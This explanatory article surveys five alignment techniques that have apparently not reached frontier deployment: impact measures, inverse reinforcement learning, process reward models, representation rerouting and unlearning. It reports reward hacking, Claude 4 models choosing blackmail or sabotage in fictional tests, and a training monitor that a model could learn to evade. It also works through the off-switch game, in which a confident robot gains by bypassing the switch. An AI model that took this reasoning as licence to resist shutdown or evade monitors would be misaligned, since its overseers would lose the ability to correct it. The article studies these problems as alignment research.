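# Alignment techniques proposed years ago that never reached frontier deployment

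## What it means for an alignment technique to reach deployment

An alignment technique is a method for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system do what people intend. Researchers have published many such techniques, but the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, document using only a few.

Some proposed alignment techniques drew wide praise and did well in early tests, and five are especially well known. Impact measures penalise a system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Process reward models grade each step of a chain of reasoning rather than only the final answer. Representation rerouting retrains a model to redirect the internal activity that leads to harmful output into something useless. Unlearning removes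 hazardous knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon, from a trained model. As of December 2026, no leading developer is known to rely on any of the five in its current models, at least not under these names.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, meaning any system that acts, by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called a reward and enters a new state. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and the location of the dirt, the actions might be moving and sucking, and the reward might be one point per gram of dirt collected. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get.

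A robot vacuum rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects may learn to empty its bag and vacuum up the same dirt again. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Much alignment research tries either to design better rewards or to limit the damage from bad ones.

The same scheme fits a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how the reward can arrive at different moments. With an outcome reward, the reward is zero for every token until the last, when the whole response gets a single score. With a process reward, the model gets a score at the end of each reasoning step.

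### How developers make and run a language model

Developers build a model in stages, and Wang and colleagues show that one formula covers all of them. Each stage adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that makes each token of some text more likely, and multiplies the adjustment by a coefficient. The stages differ in the source of the text and the size of the coefficient.

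Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, and gives each one a coefficient of 1. A token from a medical textbook counts as much as one from an ad for a fake cure, so the resulting model can continue almost any text but doesn't favor good answers over bad ones. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the coefficient at 1 but trains the model to imitate a curated set of requests with good replies.

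Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the coefficient too. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response they would prefer. The language model then writes responses of its own, and each gets the coefficient

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability the model currently gives that response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy. A positive coefficient makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The second term keeps the model close to the reference copy, and β sets how strongly.

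*Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces the industry's standard sequence of fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needed a lot of memory, since the usual version holds four models at once, but it made a better product.

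A newer stage replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer to a math problem matches the known one, or whether code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in 2025 that such outcome rewards can get a pretrained model to produce long chains of reasoning without fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning. All the stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

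Developers usually deploy a finished model with classifiers and monitors. The classifiers are smaller models that flag or block particular kinds of request and response, and the monitors search records of the model's behaviour for problems.

### Where a safety technique can enter

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safety measures at several points in this process, starting with the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes cleaning and filtering the training text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic also trains its Claude models on machine-written documents that reflect Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. In the paper's experiments, training on a large set of such documents, with an emphasis on stories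 of AIs behaving well, cut a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%.

The training reward comes next. Anthropic pays workers to choose between responses, and it runs reinforcement learning exercises that reward harmless behaviour. Nearly all of those exercises were plain conversations when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of software tools to the conversations, even though the model didn't need to use the tools, substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests where the model acted on its own.

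A technique can also act on the model's weights, or on its internal activity as it runs. Fable 5 briefly had a safeguard that could do either. According to Natural 20's *mythos 5 just got released*, a newsletter issue from the time of the launch, the safeguard screened for requests for help building a rival frontier model. Without telling the user, Anthropic could then weaken the answer by altering the prompt, applying light fine-tuning, or using steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction. Two days after the release, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with one that sends such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

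The last place an alignment technique can be deployed is the system around the model. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, have the same weights but different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request in areas such as cybersecurity or biology, the chat application passes it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user; software that calls the model directly gets a refusal by default. Classifiers can also be used during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the model during reinforcement learning and was modified so that training would not push the model to evade it.

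Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but the arrangement has lasted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the system card's description of training.

### What counts as frontier deployment

Frontier deployment means documented use of a technique in training or running a frontier model offered to users. Documentation can be a system card, a technical paper or a plain statement from the developer. It is often thin. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Fable 5. A developer's silence about a technique is therefore weak evidence that the developer does not use it. The definition includes models with few customers,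 such as Mythos 5, but excludes models used only inside the laboratory.

Using a technique in research does not count as deployment, even inside a frontier company. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on specially trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those experiments alone would make their methods promising research, but the methods count as deployed because the researchers also state that Anthropic uses them to align Claude. The distinction matters because researchers can ignore problems in an experiment that they could not ignore in a product, such as the cost of a full-scale training run, a loss of skill in an unrelated subject, or many users trying to break the safeguard.

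Interest among researchers is also a poor guide to deployment. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety lists sixteen people working on unlearning, with Google and Microsoft Research among the funders, yet unlearning has no documented frontier deployment. Arb Research roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in the companies' post-training teams, do the ordinary work of adjusting models through their outputs.

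Many techniques first reach the public in small open models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a release shows that the technique works on a model of that size, but not whether it would survive months of other training on a far larger model, or whether a company with hundreds of millions of users would accept its side effects. Use in a start-up's product is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a start-up that sells its own safety technique has a strong motive to use it, and its customers may be content with a narrower model than the general public would be.

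### Five outcomes

RLHF is the clearest case of an adopted technique. Wang and colleagues list GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems trained with it. Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles, has also been adopted. When Anthropic introduced a new version of Claude's constitution, it dated its use of the method to 2023.

A stalled technique is one that has been published but has no documented frontier deployment as of a given date. The term doesn't imply any particular reason for the lack of deployment. A technique's adoption lag is the time from its first publication to its first documented frontier deployment. For a stalled technique, this lag is known only to be longer than the time since first publication.

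A reversed technique is one that a developer tried or used and then dropped. Anthropic has described a small example in detail. Its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, so its researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained on good responses to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike the training examples it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 ever received this training. In their experiments, training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well on the original test as training on roughly 85 million tokens of the imitation dilemmas. Anthropic dropped one set of training data rather than a whole technique,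 but a reversal like this is still more informative than a stall, because the developer tried the method at full scale and had a reason to stop.

Renamed adoption is the use of a technique's central idea under another name or in altered form. This category requires the most judgement because it depends on how much an idea can change before it becomes a different one. For example, RLHF learns a reward from human choices, while inverse reinforcement learning learns one from human behaviour. If those are similar enough to count as the same idea, then inverse reinforcement learning reached the public years ago.

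A revived technique is one that was little used for years and then entered frontier deployment or active development. A technique can go through several of these outcomes over time, and its status can differ between companies.

### The five cases and the rival explanations

| Technique | Proposed | Authors' institutions | Intended entry point | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | 2017–2019 (first worked-out versions) | University of Oxford, DeepMind, Oregon State University, UC Berkeley | Training reward, as a penalty | Stalled |
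| Inverse reinforcement learning | 2000 | UC Berkeley | Training reward, inferred from behaviour | Stalled by name; arguably renamed |
| Process reward models | 2022–2023 | DeepMind, OpenAI | Training reward, step by step | Some developers tried them; outcome rewards now dominate |
| Representation rerouting | 2024 | Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University, Center for AI Safety | Weights and internal activity | Stalled; later attacks got past it |
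| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge | 2024 | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, several universities | Weights | Stalled; developers use filters and classifiers |

All five techniques act on the reward or the weights. Anthropic reports much of its recent safety work in two areas that none of them covers, choosing the training data and guarding the finished model from outside. These five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot establish a pattern.

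A technique may have stalled for any of seven reasons, and more than one may hold. AI systems may have changed, so that a method designed for agents in small simulated worlds no longer applied once the industry turned to language models. Developers may have adopted the idea under another name. They may have chosen something simpler, as when checking the final answer trains a model about as well as grading every step. The technique may have failed when determined attackers or independent researchers tested it. Developers may have met its aim by other means, for instance by blocking dangerous questions instead of using unlearning to remove the answers. The problem it solves may not yet be pressing, or the tools it needs may not yet be good enough. Or it may have come from outside the leading companies, whose staff prefer methods they developed themselves, though process reward models came from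 inside two of those companies and have fared little better.

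## Impact measures, and the view that they were built for a different kind of AI

Almost every reward omits things the designer wants left undisturbed, and impact measures address this gap. Suppose a robot is rewarded for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot will knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the reward doesn't cover vases. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room may also contain a lamp, a laptop and a cat, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. An impact measure instead penalizes side effects in general, meaning changes to the surroundings that the task doesn't require.

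Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a flat ban on irreversible acts would stop it from doing its job. They instead subtract a penalty from the reward at each step. The agent receives r − β·d, where r is the task's reward, d measures how far the world is from a reference state called the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a sensible β, the penalty for breaking a vase is larger than the small gain from a shorter walk, but the reward for an omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

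Impact measures attracted little research at first. In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) notes that a survey of the first five years after the researcher Stuart Armstrong's original suggestions covered only four papers. Two proposals then drew most of the attention, relative reachability from DeepMind and attainable utility preservation from Oregon State University and UC Berkeley.

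### Two measures on one small grid

A grid of six squares is enough to work out both penalties by hand. The robot starts at the top left and earns 1 point for reaching the top right. The vase stands between those two squares and breaks if the robot enters its square.

| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | empty |

The straight route takes two moves, and the detour through the bottom row takes four. A state is the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The robot can be on any of five squares while the vase is intact and any of six once it is broken, so there are eleven states.

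Relative reachability penalises an action for putting states out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[ γ_r^N ]

where π is a policy, N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ_r is a discount of at most 1. In a world without chance, setting γ_r to 1 makes R equal to 1 if the robot can get to y at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is

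d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. The sum runs over every state y, and taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

The baseline here is a robot that stays at the start, and γ_r is 1. From the start, the robot can reach all eleven states. If it breaks the vase, it can never again reach the five states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it takes the detour, it can still reach all eleven states, so the penalty is zero.

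Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then did as well as possible by R_i. Doing nothing, the "no-op" action, is written ∅. The agent then trains on

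R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · [ Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅) ]

R is the task's reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal. The denominator scales the result so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The penalty counts gains as much as losses because an agent that disabled its off switch would become better able to pursue nearly any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this.

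The robot has two auxiliary goals and a discount factor of 0.9. The first goal gives one point for every step that ends with the vase intact. The second gives one point for every step that ends with the robot on the top-right square, whatever happens to the vase. One point on every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and each step of delay before the points start multiplies that total by 0.9.

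| First move | Q_1 | Q_2 | Change from doing nothing | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step into the vase | 0 | 9 | 10 + 0.9 | 10.9 / 18.1 ≈ 0.60 |
| Step down to start the detour | 10 | 7.29 | 0 + 0.81 | 0.81 / 18.1 ≈ 0.04 |

Over the whole trip, with later steps discounted, the straight route is worth 0.900 − 0.702λ and the detour is worth 0.729 − 0.166λ. The robot smashes the vase if λ is below about 0.32, goes around it if λ is between 0.32 and 4.4, and never sets out if λ is higher, since doing nothing incurs no penalty.

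In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Krakovna suggested finding that middle range by starting with a penalty so strong that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent begins to act. She called the method ad hoc and said that too large a step could skip the useful range.

### The choice of baseline

Nothing in this grid changes unless the robot acts, so it doesn't reveal a problem that Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated with a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish rides a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent's only task is to reach a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is still on the belt, the customer's meal counts as damage, so the agent takes the dish away to preserve its future options. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

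A different baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, removes interference but creates an incentive to offset. Suppose the vase is on the belt and will fall and break at the next step unless the robot lifts it off, and the robot earns a one-time reward for the rescue. The first auxiliary goal from the grid is enough to show the problem: it is worth 10 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken. Before scaling, the penalties are:

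| Baseline | Lifting the vase off | Each later step with the vase safe | Smashing it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never acted | 10 | 10 | 0, and nothing from then on |
| The agent does nothing at this step | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under the first baseline, the vase in the imagined world stays broken forever, so a robot that keeps the real vase safe incurs a penalty at every step. Its best plan is to collect the reward for the rescue and then smash the vase. The second baseline, called stepwise inaction, starts each comparison from the current world. The robot incurs one penalty for the rescue and has no reason to smash the vase afterward, because that would incur another. Attainable utility preservation uses this baseline.

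Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. Putting a vase on the belt breaks nothing at first, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Both research groups dealt with this by simulating several more steps of inaction after each option and comparing the results.

Krakovna later gave up the stepwise baseline for another reason, which she explained on AXRP. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping. Doing nothing would then leave the door open to wind and burglars, so the agent is penalized for closing it, even though the owner wants this kind of offsetting. She wasn't satisfied with the older baseline either, because the longer an agent operates, the more the real world differs from one in which it never acted. When the host of AXRP raised the door example with Turner later that year, Turner had no solution.

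### From gridworlds to SafeLife

The first experiments used gridworlds, small simulated worlds like the one above. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple agent for 10,000 episodes in each world, with every combination of three baselines and three kinds of measure. They tried eight penalty strengths, kept the best and averaged over 20 runs. They scored the agent from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the ideal, and hid the score from it.

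In one world, the shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. An agent with no penalty scored 0. An agent with a cruder penalty, based only on whether it could return to the baseline state, also scored 0, because moving the box in any direction made returning impossible and incurred the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1. In the sushi restaurant, these two measures scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either of the other baselines.

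Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, including one with an off switch. Their full method, with 30 random auxiliary goals, passed all five tests, and every variant that changed a design choice failed at least one. The original form of relative reachability failed two: the agent disabled the off switch, and it put the rescued vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the result is better evidence about those choices than about whether to measure states or goals. In the world with a crate, five random goals were enough. They attribute this to abilities being related. An agent that has wedged a crate into a corner, for example, is less able to achieve almost any goal that involves the crate.

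These worlds were tiny, and the exact form of relative reachability could not scale beyond them because it compares every pair of states. That means 121 pairs for the grid above and a trillion for a world with a million states. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes earlier work on side effects as generally limited to simple gridworlds.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around adding and removing living cells, and it earns points for building patterns in marked squares or clearing away red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its points. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

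Agents trained only for points learned the game but wrecked the green patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The penalty gave some protection in levels where nothing moved by itself, though safety remained poor. In levels with "spawners", which create new life at random, it gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners.

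In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended attainable utility preservation from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, which has billions. They used a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network then learned the Q-values for that reward over a million steps. Finally, the agent trained on its task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty slowly rose.

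The table compares the resulting agents to agents trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. The last column describes a naive penalty on every changed cell.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward | Naive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% of the unpenalised level | Higher | Also few side effects, but less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
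| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The last row is the most impressive because the penalised agent did less damage and also earned more reward. Each run took only 8 hours of GPU time, compared with 6 without a penalty. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to grow with the number of levels, though they stayed below those of unpenalised agents. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers. Raising the final penalty to five times its usual strength made the agent more cautious, and raising it further stopped the agent from moving.

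### The dispute of 2018 and 2019

Before the SafeLife results, alignment researchers were already arguing about whether any impact measure could be useful. Rohin Shah raised the central objection. According to Barnett, he thought it was hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still leave the AI able to do something useful. It is easy to meet two of these conditions. For example, a prohibitive penalty on every action is independent of human values and safe, but the AI does nothing. A measure that fully captured human values could be safe and useful, but writing down human values is the problem that impact measures were meant to avoid.

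The physical size of an effect is a poor guide to its importance. Every action stirs the air and gives off heat, and taking a different route to work can change who meets whom and which children are born. An impact measure that doesn't draw on human values has no principled way to ignore such effects while still counting the ones that matter. Krakovna, on AXRP, gave an example from Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill may matter a great deal if it is some special kind of water, and the robot can't tell which without knowing what people care about. Shah suspected that attainable utility preservation would stop an AI from designing a robot to care for the elderly, unless the penalty was loose enough to allow a catastrophe.

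Oliver Habryka had broader doubts. Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research, yet wrote in the grant report that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. The recommendation was based on how Turner worked, and Habryka explicitly declined to endorse the research direction. Turner responded by listing his own reasons for pessimism and asking critics to explain theirs. One of his reasons was that competition would push companies to cut corners on any safety measure that slowed them down. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned the kind of disaster that impact measures were supposed to prevent. Christiano expected people to lose control gradually as AI changed the world ever faster. They would need AI that did a great deal to help them, and it was unclear what "low impact" would mean in that situation.

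Turner's main reply to Shah was that claims of impossibility had a bad record in this field. Several problems that had looked impossible had since been solved, and the version being criticized was two months of one person's work. In a comment on Barnett's article, he accepted that Shah's three requirements were "about right", but he preferred to test whether people could still correct the AI and whether the right goal would still be achievable when they did. He argued that this requires an agent to avoid gaining or losing power, which is a narrower demand than respecting everything people value.

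Krakovna conceded more, saying that independence from human values didn't matter much in itself as long as an impact measure was easier to build than a complete account of those values. Her worries included air molecules and chance meetings, and she proposed testing the measures on something bigger than a gridworld, such as Atari games, to find out how serious those worries were. By 2021 she thought a measure probably couldn't be both value-free and useful.

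Neither side had a proof, and SafeLife provides only limited evidence. It shows that a penalty that encodes no human values can reduce damage while leaving an agent useful. But the damage consisted of disturbed green cells, and the penalty only had to reduce it. Shah required a measure to stop every catastrophic plan, including those of an agent capable enough to look for loopholes.

### The case that language models left the method without a use

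Turner's SafeLife paper came out in June 2020. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and the systems companies were building no longer resembled an agent walking around a grid. Inverse reinforcement learning faced the same shift. The best argument that this shift made impact measures inapplicable is that their formulas require a set of states, a no-op action and Q-values for auxiliary goals, none of which a text model has in a usable form.

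A language model's state is the text so far, which only grows, so each token rules out every text that would have continued differently. By symmetry, each ordinary token rules out the same number of texts. Relative reachability would therefore penalize the next token of a soup recipe as much as the next token of a recipe for nerve gas. It would miss the effects that matter, which are on the reader, because the state includes only the text.

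The no-op is no easier to find. An empty reply, a refusal and an early stop are all candidates, but none is neutral for someone who has just described the symptoms of a stroke. In SafeLife, the agent could learn Q-values, which estimate what it can still achieve, over millions of steps that took little compute. Nobody has a simulator of what a reader will still be able to achieve after reading a reply, and a reward model's score measures something else.

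Language models also made the problem look less urgent. Designers wanted a general penalty because they couldn't list every side effect in advance. With a chatbot, most of the harm is in the text, so people can read two responses and mark the worse one without such a list. Developers used this kind of human feedback for chatbots. Krakovna and colleagues had considered human feedback as an alternative in 2018, but they thought it unclear how well an agent could learn general caution that way and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable.

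### Whether the method was failing already

The shift explains why a company training a chatbot would have had little reason to try an impact measure. It doesn't explain as well why the inventors lost confidence. Turner told AXRP in September 2021, before InstructGPT, that he was no longer as excited about using impact measures to make very powerful AI safe. He pictured the penalty as a knob and argued that even if researchers built it correctly, competing firms would each be tempted to allow a little more impact, and one of them would eventually go too far. He added that the method did nothing about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system really pursues the objective its designers gave it. GPT-3 was already a year old, so the change in the field may have influenced him, but these objections apply to robots as much as to chatbots.

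Language models made it harder to define inaction and choose a useful set of states, but impact measures faced both problems from the start. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so an agent measured against that baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. The SafeLife paper acknowledges that some environments have no no-op action. On AXRP, Krakovna said that doing nothing isn't well defined in the real world, and that a useful set of states would have to track the things people care about and ignore the positions of molecules. A household robot would have faced the same problems.

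In little more than a year, the experiments had gone from environments with dozens of states to environments with billions, and they were still giving good results, but the method was unfinished. In 2021 Krakovna said that nobody had yet run the basic test of putting an agent in a realistic simulated room with some vases and seeing whether the penalty made it walk around them.

Language models have since become agents that edit files and operate websites, which partly tests the two explanations. A file system is a state, and declining to run a command is a fair approximation of a no-op. If the only obstacle had been that language models were chatbots, the original method should now be usable again. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the penalty to these agents and keeps the comparison with a cautious baseline. But it replaces the Q-values,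 the hardest part to compute outside a small simulated world, with scores from any available evaluator.

On this evidence, researchers had doubts about impact measures before the field moved to language models, and the move removed the main reason to resolve them. Krakovna had already acknowledged that nobody might ever put an impact measure into an advanced AI. She thought the work would still be useful because ideas such as interference and offsetting give researchers specific faults to look for in any reward that a system learns from people.

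## Inverse reinforcement learning, and the view that it was adopted under another name

An impact measure steers a robot around a vase whether or not the owner cares about vases. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer what the owner cares about. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour, usually a person's, and looking for a reward that would explain it. If the owner always walks around the vase, even though the straight route is shorter, the owner probably values the vase.

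Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave three methods for inferring a reward function from behavior. Two assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every state. The third is more realistic and works from a limited number of trajectories, which are records of the states someone passed through and the actions they took.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its method performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. That is enough for teaching a machine a skill, but alignment researchers wanted the reward itself, because a capable system will face situations that no expert has demonstrated.

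### The maximum-entropy model

People are inconsistent, and early methods had trouble when no sensible reward made the observed behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that people take better trajectories more often:

P(ξ) = exp(r(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(r(ξ′))

Here ξ is a trajectory, r(ξ) is its total reward, and the sum runs over every trajectory the person could have taken. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the statistical principle of choosing, from all the distributions that fit the observations, the one that makes no further assumptions.

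On the grid with the vase, suppose that each move costs the owner 1 point, that a broken vase costs v points, and that the two-move straight route and the four-move detour are the only routes. The straight route is then worth −2 − v and the detour −4, so

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − v))

An owner who doesn't care about the vase (v = 0) takes the detour 12% of the time, and an owner with v = 5 takes it 95% of the time. A learner that starts with even odds between the two should be 89% confident in v = 5 after seeing one detour and 98% confident after two. Keeping a probability for each possible reward is known as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007.

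Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It inferred how the drivers weighed factors such as road type, speed and turns, then predicted their routes on 7,403 trips not used to fit it. On average, the predictions matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for assuming that drivers take the fastest route and 75% to 78% for earlier kinds of inverse reinforcement learning. The method worked on a real problem, though the possible actions were turns on a known map.

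### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt their reward. First, a robot that adopts the reward of someone making breakfast will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to increase the person's reward. Second, people going about their business are poor teachers. For example, someone making coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

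"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" instead proposes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching what the human does. Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot has a reason to learn.

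"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people never make this kind of sacrifice.

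### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then asked whether a robot of this kind would let people turn it off (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*). In their game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the human it doesn't know. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

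Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20, and the robot is 80% confident that it is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human knows the true value and never errs, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the human blocks the bad action. The robot gains an average of 4 points by deferring, even though it expected the action to turn out well.

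Real people make mistakes. If the robot believes with probability p that its action is good, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait, no human error | Wait, 10% error | Wait, 40% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | −1 |
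| 80% | 4 | 0 | 8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

If the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot should defer until its confidence reaches about 95%, and above that it does better by bypassing the off switch. A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of human error makes deferring worse than bypassing the switch. If the human errs 40% of the time, deferring isn't worthwhile in any row of the table.

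The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which people err less when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They accepted that the robot should sometimes not defer to the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

A robot that knows too little about what people want is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the reward only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn about the reward from those sources, and then decide for itself.

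### Why behaviour doesn't settle the reward

The main difficulty that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* addresses is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since nothing the person does could be a mistake. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

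A worse ambiguity appears once the learner allows for irrational people. It then has to infer both the person's reward and their planner, the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour. Two very different owners would both walk around the vase:

| Reward for straight route | Reward for detour | Planner | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Choose the highest reward | Takes the detour |
| 0 | −1 | Choose the lowest reward | Takes the detour |

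The first owner wants the vase intact and acts sensibly, while the second wants it broken and gets every decision wrong. Watching them in other rooms wouldn't distinguish them, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. A robot could therefore predict a person perfectly without knowing what the person wants. The paper also argues that preferring simple explanations to far-fetched ones is not enough to solve this problem.

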